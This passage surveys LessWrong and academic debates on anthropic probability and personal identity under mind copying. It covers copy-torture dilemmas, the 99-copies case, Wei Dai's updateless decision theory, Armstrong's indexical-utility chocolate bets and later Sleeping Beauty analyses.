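The commenter who devised this case believed that, on the third horn, you should feel no relief at seeing green. Someone replied that this follows only if feelings of relief have to match the facts in a particular way. The first commenter then refined the claim, saying that the relief would be a leftover human intuition rather than a rational expectation of having escaped.

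Even the weaker version goes too far against selfishness by causal descent. The person in the green room knows that her later self will get only the dust, and she can be glad of that without believing in a thread. The weaker version works better against selfishness by resemblance, because the person in the red room has nearly all the same memories and traits. The fear beforehand is harder to explain on either view. You know for certain that two people will resemble you and descend from you equally, and that only one of them will be tortured. Should you be as afraid as if you were certain of being tortured, or half as afraid? Expecting each room with a probability of 50% gives a clear answer, but defenders of the third horn can't use that probability.

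Another participant proposed a trade to find out how much people would care about their copies. The person in the green room may flip a fair coin. Flipping it makes the torture slightly milder, but on heads the two people swap punishments. Someone who valued her copy exactly as much as herself would flip the coin for even the smallest reduction. He thought essentially no human would, because pain is so overwhelming to us, but he considered this a fact about humans and not about every possible agent.

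The inventor of the rooms would probably have refused to flip the coin for a stranger, but he was unsure what to do if the person in the red room was basically himself. He suggested that the answer depends on whether an agent defines itself by its future, which makes the other copy a stranger, or by its past, which makes the two almost the same person. Whether someone accepts the trade therefore depends on what they care about, and people who agree on every fact about the rooms could still choose differently.

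### Ninety-nine copies

In March 2010 rwallace, another LessWrong contributor, tried to show that anticipation breaks down even without merging or quantum branches. His post, *The I-Less Eye: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Anthropic Trilemma*, is set in a future where the law limits each person to a hundred simultaneous versions, including the original, who alone owns the estate. A customer orders her full allowance of 99 copies. The machine makes them one at a time, always from the original, and each copy learns its number before the machine makes the next.

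When the copies are made one at a time, as in Turchin's example, the customer's chance of still being the original seems to halve with each copy, ending at 0.5⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. A prototype machine can make all 99 copies at once, which gives her a chance of 1 in 100. For *n* copies, the chance is 0.5ⁿ if they are made one at a time and 1/(*n* + 1) if they are made together. Both methods produce the same hundred people, one of whom owns the estate.

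She pays extra for the prototype and turns out to be the original. Then a friend looks up the specifications and finds that the machine takes nearly three milliseconds per copy, so her chance may have been 0.5⁹⁹ after all. She protests that she is more likely to be hallucinating the whole conversation, and wonders whether such short intervals might give a probability in between, perhaps one in a thousand or one in a million.

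Some commenters thought the arithmetic was wrong. One worked through the case of two copies. After the first copying, the original and the first copy should each think it 50% likely that they are about to hear that they are a copy. The first copy hears this and takes no further part. After the second copying, the original and the second copy should each think the same, while the first copy expects no further news. None of the three people should assign a probability of 0.25, the product of the two halves, to anything. Even after the ninety-ninth copying, the commenter would put the probability of hearing that he was a copy at 50%.

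The objection is correct about what people should believe when they wake up, but the customer was deciding which machine to pay for before she was copied. If her future is a single thread that follows one path at random each time she is copied, she can be the original after the second copying only if she was the original after the first, so multiplying is right. Under Grace's distinction between what to expect beforehand and what to believe afterwards, 0.5⁹⁹ and 50% needn't conflict. Another commenter rejected even the first step. He expected to be the original with 100% probability and the copy with 100% probability, because both would remember expecting it.

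The customer can't find anything in the world that her extra payment improved. Dai raised a similar worry in a comment on the post, using a choice about pushing a button. rwallace concluded that anticipation isn't fundamental. It works well in the situations it evolved for, just as the word "alive" works well for people and rocks, but there doesn't have to be a single answer to whether a virus is alive or whether a beehive is one organism. Similarly, there doesn't have to be a single number for the customer's chance of being the original.

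He then checked whether his view left any well-defined questions unanswered. You can be sure you won't wake up as Britney Spears, because the atoms in her brain would have to rearrange themselves to encode your memories and personality. The trick in Yudkowsky's lottery doesn't work, because at the end you are still a winner in no more than one in several million branches, and that is what "winning the lottery" means if it means anything definite. Someone who means something else has asked an ill-defined question and may choose any answer.

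That verdict depends on looking at the end result. In the same post, rwallace discussed the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes a woman once or twice depending on a coin toss and makes her forget any earlier awakening. He gave a 1/3 chance that she is in the branch with one awakening, because two thirds of her waking moments are in the other. If we count the lottery player's waking moments the same way, 99.9% of those during the ten seconds are wins. He could say that both figures are correct answers to different questions. But the player, about to suspend her program, would still want to know which to expect, and he would reply that she can choose.

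## Wei Dai's updateless answer and the choices it leaves open

Even if no single probability of experiencing a win is correct, the player still has to make decisions, such as whether to pay for the computing time. Wei Dai thought she could make them without assigning probabilities to her future experiences. After raising the copying question in 1997, he spent a long time trying to make such probabilities work for people who can copy and merge themselves, and eventually gave up. In August 2009, some weeks before Yudkowsky's post, he published an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. LessWrong readers came to call it updateless decision theory, or UDT.

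### How UDT chooses

Dai treats an agent as a program that takes all its memories and observations as input and outputs a decision. The universe is a larger program that runs the agent, perhaps in many places. Choosing an output for a given input therefore settles what happens everywhere the agent receives that input, and everywhere that anything else performs an equivalent calculation. The agent works out how each output would affect the history of the whole world, then picks the output with the best results.

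McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this as a formula. The expected utility of answering input X with output Y is

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is how much the agent values it, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that this history would occur if the agent answered X with Y. The sum is over all histories. Dai called M the agent's "mathematical intuition" and left how it works as an open problem.

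In a later version, the agent chooses a policy, which assigns an output to every possible input, before it receives any input. This helps when copies have to behave differently. Suppose two copies, numbered 1 and 2, each know their own number and win a prize only if they press different buttons. An agent that considers one input at a time cannot coordinate the two choices, but a policy can assign the left button to number 1 and the right to number 2.

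Dai's first example was Counterfactual Mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks you for $100. On tails, he gives you $10,000 if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once you see heads, paying looks like a loss. But a UDT agent compares the policies as they stood before the toss. Paying was then worth an average of $4,950 and refusing was worth nothing, so the agent pays.

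An updateless agent still responds to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, it must give the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn is red, starting with five red balls and five white. The best policy is to answer 5/10 at first and 4/9 after a red ball. The agent's answer depends on what it has seen, even though it never rules out the sequences that conflict with what it saw or recalculates the probabilities of the rest.

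A lottery player who followed UDT would decide beforehand what anyone who reads "You won!" should do. The probability of winning would stay at one in a billion. The trillion copies would matter only because a trillion people would carry out the policy, and she would have to decide how much she cares about what happens to each of them. She wouldn't need a probability of being one of the copies, or of becoming one.

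Dai thought that anyone who gives up self-locating probabilities has to give up anticipation as well. He imagined a forgetful driver who comes to two identical-looking junctions and must decide whether to turn off without knowing which one he is at. If he will find out straight after deciding, his expectation of learning that he is at the first junction should surely equal his present probability of being there. Without that probability, he can't have the expectation either.

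### Why people can't simply switch

In his reply under *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Dai wrote that anticipation and the sense of continuous experience are evolutionary adaptations that will become harmful once minds can be copied and merged. If evolution had given us UDT instead, the puzzle wouldn't arise. But evolution gave us preferences about the experiences we anticipate, and there is no obvious way to translate these into preferences about the history of the world.

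Suppose someone is going to torture you in an hour, and you can spend that hour making copies of yourself who won't be tortured. If you make 99, you might anticipate only a 1% chance of being the victim, but there will be as much torture as before. To decide with UDT whether to make the copies, you would have to say how much better a world with one victim and 99 spared copies is than a world with only the victim, and you can't work that out from your wish not to be tortured.

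Dai tentatively suggested filling such gaps with whatever preference would bring the most evolutionary success. He saw that the most successful preference depends on which worlds you consider. In worlds where the winning lottery numbers are always the digits of pi, the most successful creatures are those that expect this. He hoped that ideas from algorithmic complexity theory might supply a natural way to weight worlds. Another participant pointed out that asking what evolution would do is different from recommending that we do it.

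Someone else said giving up the thread of experience would amount to death. Dai admitted he probably wouldn't want to give it up either, but thought that if he kept it, he would start making crazy decisions once copying became possible. He said he might create a copy that used UDT, give it most of his resources and live a single-threaded life under its protection.

In 2010, commenting on rwallace's story about the 99 copies, Dai offered an argument against relying on anticipation at all. Someone copies you and labels the two copies A and B at random. A has a button. If A presses it, A will be tortured, and if A doesn't, B will be tortured for longer. Before the copying, you would want A to press. But if A anticipates anything, it anticipates being tortured only if it presses. Dai expected a human copy to refuse to press, whatever anyone argued. He thought an ideally rational copy would press,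 because refusing would go against the earlier preference. It would then have to mind B's torture as much as its own, and its anticipation would play no part in the decision.

This assumes that A should stay loyal to a plan made before A existed as a separate person. Someone who cares only about her own causal descendants has a consistent reason to refuse. According to another commenter, the drawback of that position is that copying a human mind also copies its selfish way of picking out a future, which in effect changes what the agent values. People who foresee this will want to bind their copies in advance.

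### What UDT doesn't predict

Yudkowsky objected that UDT can't serve as advice about what to believe, because it gives you an action without predicting what you will see next. He also understood it to forbid all updating, so that an agent would still give weight to 2 + 2 = 5 after working out the sum. Dai asked why the lack of predictions mattered, since Yudkowsky mainly wanted a decision theory for programming an AI. Yudkowsky answered that he cares about what he sees next, so the AI has to care about it too.

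Dai replied that this was his own point about preferences. If evolution made a "mistake" by stating our preferences in terms of anticipation, we needn't throw them out, but they are no more fundamental than a fear of stepping into a teleporter. Yudkowsky denied that the difficulty was one of translation. He objected that UDT kept some weight on false arithmetic, which he would never see come true, so he didn't want to translate his preferences into it. Dai said he conceived of UDT differently. In his view, an agent should update on its own internal computations but not on input from outside.

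That answers the complaint about arithmetic, but it relies heavily on the "mathematical intuition" that Dai had left unspecified. It does not help answer the question of what Yudkowsky will see.

Another LessWrong contributor later found it ironic that Dai had invented UDT to understand anthropic reasoning, because it mostly avoided the problem. Dai replied that he had never hidden this, and had written that UDT converts anthropic problems into ethical ones. His example was a choice between two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many people. A cheap experiment could show which is true, and wrongly assuming the larger universe would be a disaster. Someone who uses SIA is already so sure of the larger universe that the experiment looks like a waste of money. Under UDT the theories keep their original probabilities, but skipping the experiment saves a trillion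 people a dollar each for every person it kills, and whether that is acceptable is a moral question.

The critic still thought that some anthropic questions must have definite answers, such as what frequencies someone will observe over many copying experiments. Dai replied that an outsider can already say which observers will remember which frequencies, and described a case in which the frequencies are a bad guide to what to guess. In each round, an experimenter makes two copies of a man called A, and all three guess whether they are A, then learn the answer. For everyone who guessed correctly, the experimenter makes a further copy, who eats a cake. Only A survives the round. After many rounds he remembers having been A every time, yet a policy of guessing "not A" produces two cakes per round instead of one. The critic called it cheating to kill observers and then leave them out of the count,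 since only a third of those who learned the answer learned that they were A.

### Armstrong's chocolate bars

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, tried to work out the ethical side in three posts in February 2011. He replaced "what do I anticipate?" with questions about bets, such as whether he would give up a chocolate bar now so that a future copy could have two. He called the wish for chocolate indexical utility, because it concerns what happens to oneself, and distinguished it from wishes about the world in general, such as the wish that nobody go hungry. He used an ordinary lottery with million-to-one odds against winning, and a win still produced a trillion copies.

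In *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*, Armstrong follows his intuitions. A hundred copies enjoying the same thing seem no better to him than one, so before the draw he cares about the average utility of his future copies. Once he is a copy, he cares about his own chocolate and uses SIA to judge where he is. Before the draw, he would refuse to give up a bar so that every winning copy could have two, because the average gain is only two millionths of a bar. During the ten seconds, before reading the screen, everyone awake gets a similar offer to give up one bar now and receive two if they have won. He accepts this offer because SIA now gives odds of a million to one that he has won.

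Armstrong gives the expected gain from this last bet as 1999/1001, or about two bars, but his odds imply a gain of 2 × 1,000,000/1,000,001 − 1, or about one bar. He seems to have used the odds from Yudkowsky's lottery, where winners outweigh losers by only 1,000 to 1, and to have subtracted the price of the bet only for losers. He would accept the bet with either figure.

However, before the draw he would have paid nearly a whole bar to stop his later self from accepting. This preference reversal makes him a money pump, someone who can be led into a loss through trades that each seem worthwhile. A commenter compared it to temporary amnesia, where you might reasonably pay to protect yourself from a choice you will later make in ignorance. Armstrong's copies differ from an amnesiac, who has lost a fact that would change her mind. They know the rules of the lottery as well as he did, and they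 bet differently because they care about different people.

In *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma II*, he looked for a consistent rule, starting from four assumptions:

1. The number of copies has no value in itself.
2. There are no preference reversals. He would never pay now to change what a later copy decides, nor would a copy pay to change his decision.
3. In purely personal matters, such as whether to have chocolate or coffee, all copies choose as he would.
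4. No copy has a special status in itself.

Armstrong sometimes puts his own chocolate ahead of the good of the world. If a copy will do the same, the second assumption requires him to approve now, so he must already care about that copy's chocolate. The copies must also care about one another. Otherwise one could accept a tiny gain at another's expense, and Armstrong would want it to refuse if the gain were small enough.

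That leaves the choice between averaging and adding, which he settled with an example about timing. Suppose extra copies will exist only between ten and twenty minutes from now, and he can have one chocolate bar now, two in ten minutes or three in twenty. A commenter calculated that with ten extra copies who get no chocolate, averaging makes the two bars worth only 2/11, so he would rather have one bar now than two in ten minutes. But the third assumption requires him to choose as he would if the copies didn't exist, so personal utility must add up across copies.

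| Offer, at a price of one bar | Averaging, then selfish copies | Adding |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw: two bars for one copy after a win | refuse | refuse |
| Before the draw: two bars for every copy after a win | refuse (gain of 2 millionths) | accept (gain of 2 million) |
| Before the draw: two bars for the merged survivor after a win | refuse | refuse |
| In the ten seconds, result unknown: two bars if you have won | accept | accept |
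| In the ten seconds, after seeing a win: two bars for the merged survivor | accept | accept |

Adding removes the reversal, because he now approves in advance of the bet his copies will take. The last row holds only if one copy's choice is considered alone. If all trillion winners give up a bar and the survivor gets only two in total, the trade is terrible, but Armstrong had excluded cases where copies' decisions are linked.

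In the third post he gave three readings of the choice to accept a bet offered before anyone has read the screen. With SIA, a person awake then thinks she has almost certainly won, so she bets. With SSA, she still thinks her chance of having won is one in a million, but she values chocolate a trillion times more if there are a trillion copies. She can also keep the ordinary odds and ordinary tastes and reason that, if she has won, her decision settles a trillion bets at once. Each calculation favours betting by a million to one, and no experiment could distinguish between them. Armstrong preferred the last, which is close to UDT, for its elegance. On that reading he never comes to expect that he has won, whereas under SIA he does.

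But adding has an unwelcome consequence. The commenter with the ten-copy example noted that if each copy also gets two bars, the total is 22, against three for waiting without copies. You should then be willing to give up 18 bars to have ten duplicates who eat some chocolate and vanish. He would rather have two bars than one bar and a million such duplicates, and thought any theory that ranked them the other way should be rejected. Armstrong's first assumption doesn't help, because he meant only that no particular number of copies is lucky or unlucky. He agreed that his results were counterintuitive, and said that his rules, like those of expected utility, were an ideal that humans can't fully follow.

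The objection applies to the lottery trick itself. If ten seconds of believing you have won is worth one chocolate bar, then at Armstrong's odds a trillion copies who believe it are worth a million bars on average, so the player should run the procedure. She would do it to create a vast amount of brief happiness, without expecting to be rich afterwards.

Averaging may still be defensible. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) applies a more developed version of his approach to Sleeping Beauty, whom an experimenter wakes once on heads and twice on tails. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails. She should pay up to £2/3 for it if she adds up the results of her awakenings, and up to £1/2 if she averages them. Both policies are consistent as long as she keeps the same attitude when she wakes. The reversal in the 2011 post happened because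 the agent averaged beforehand but was selfish and used SIA afterwards.

Selfishness turned out to be the hard case. Suppose there is no original Beauty, and the coin determines whether the experimenter creates one woman or two. A selfish woman might care only about her own body and place no value on a world where only the other woman exists. She should then pay up to £2/3. If she counts whoever exists in that world as herself, because that person has the same psychology, she should pay only up to £1/2. Armstrong concluded that selfishness isn't a stable concept. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's player, who wants to know what will happen to *her* and has to define selfishness before she can use UDT to decide what to do.

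### The argument since then

When someone asked Dai about the puzzle about twelve years after the post, he wasn't aware of any significant progress. He had mostly stopped working on it, because progress was slow and he thought his time was better spent securing a future in which people could continue such work.

Conitzer (2017), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, showed that when the winnings from separate awakenings simply add up, a Beauty who gives heads a probability of 1/3 and considers only what her own act causes will always do as well as possible, as judged the day before, while one who says 1/2 sometimes won't. He doubted that this settles what she should believe, because strange actions can have causes other than strange beliefs.

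Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, went further in 2024. He defended updating on one's own existence even for people who follow evidential decision theory, which counts the matching choices of one's copies among the results of an act. Critics say that such people count their copies twice, once in the probabilities and once in the results. In one example, Beauty accepts a bet on Sunday that wins her $15 on heads and loses her $15 on tails, plus a tiny bonus for accepting. At each awakening, she is offered another bet that loses her $20 on heads and wins her $5 on tails, again with a bonus. She now gives tails a probability of 2/3 and knows that she will win twice if the coin landed tails. Her expected win of 2/3 × $10 therefore equals her expected loss of 1/3 × $20, and the bonus leads her to accept. Together the bets lose her about $5 whichever way the coin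 lands.

DiGiovanni replied that Beauty will commit on Sunday to refusing the later bet if she can. If she can't, she will think tails more likely when she wakes, and he saw no reason for her to act on a point of view she no longer has. He thought it bizarre to adjust beliefs about the world to suit a theory of choice. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) explores adjustments of roughly that kind, including beliefs that cover one's own future actions. DiGiovanni mentioned Yudkowsky's lottery only in passing, as a counterintuitive case that raises no new kind of difficulty.

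Dai answered that people who foresee their later selves acting against their present wishes will want to make themselves updateless and give up indexical preferences. Most thinkers in the universe would then descend from people who had done so, and it would be strange if updating were correct and almost nobody did it. DiGiovanni didn't find this strange, because those thinkers had been bound by their predecessors and he had not. Dai then asked which probabilities a person should freeze. If you can decide to act on today's probabilities, you could equally act on those you had at fifteen, because you would have made the same decision then if you had known about the idea. He didn't know the answer, and said he was in essentially the same position as when he first wrote about where selfish values come from.

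More recently, Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, set up a framework for observers with identical copies that obeys the standard axioms of probability, to let researchers compare the rival approaches precisely. If it works, self-locating probabilities at least make sense, though a player could still make her choices without them. Two months later, in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai listed both probability theory and decision theory among the philosophical problems he had tried to make clearer to himself and others.
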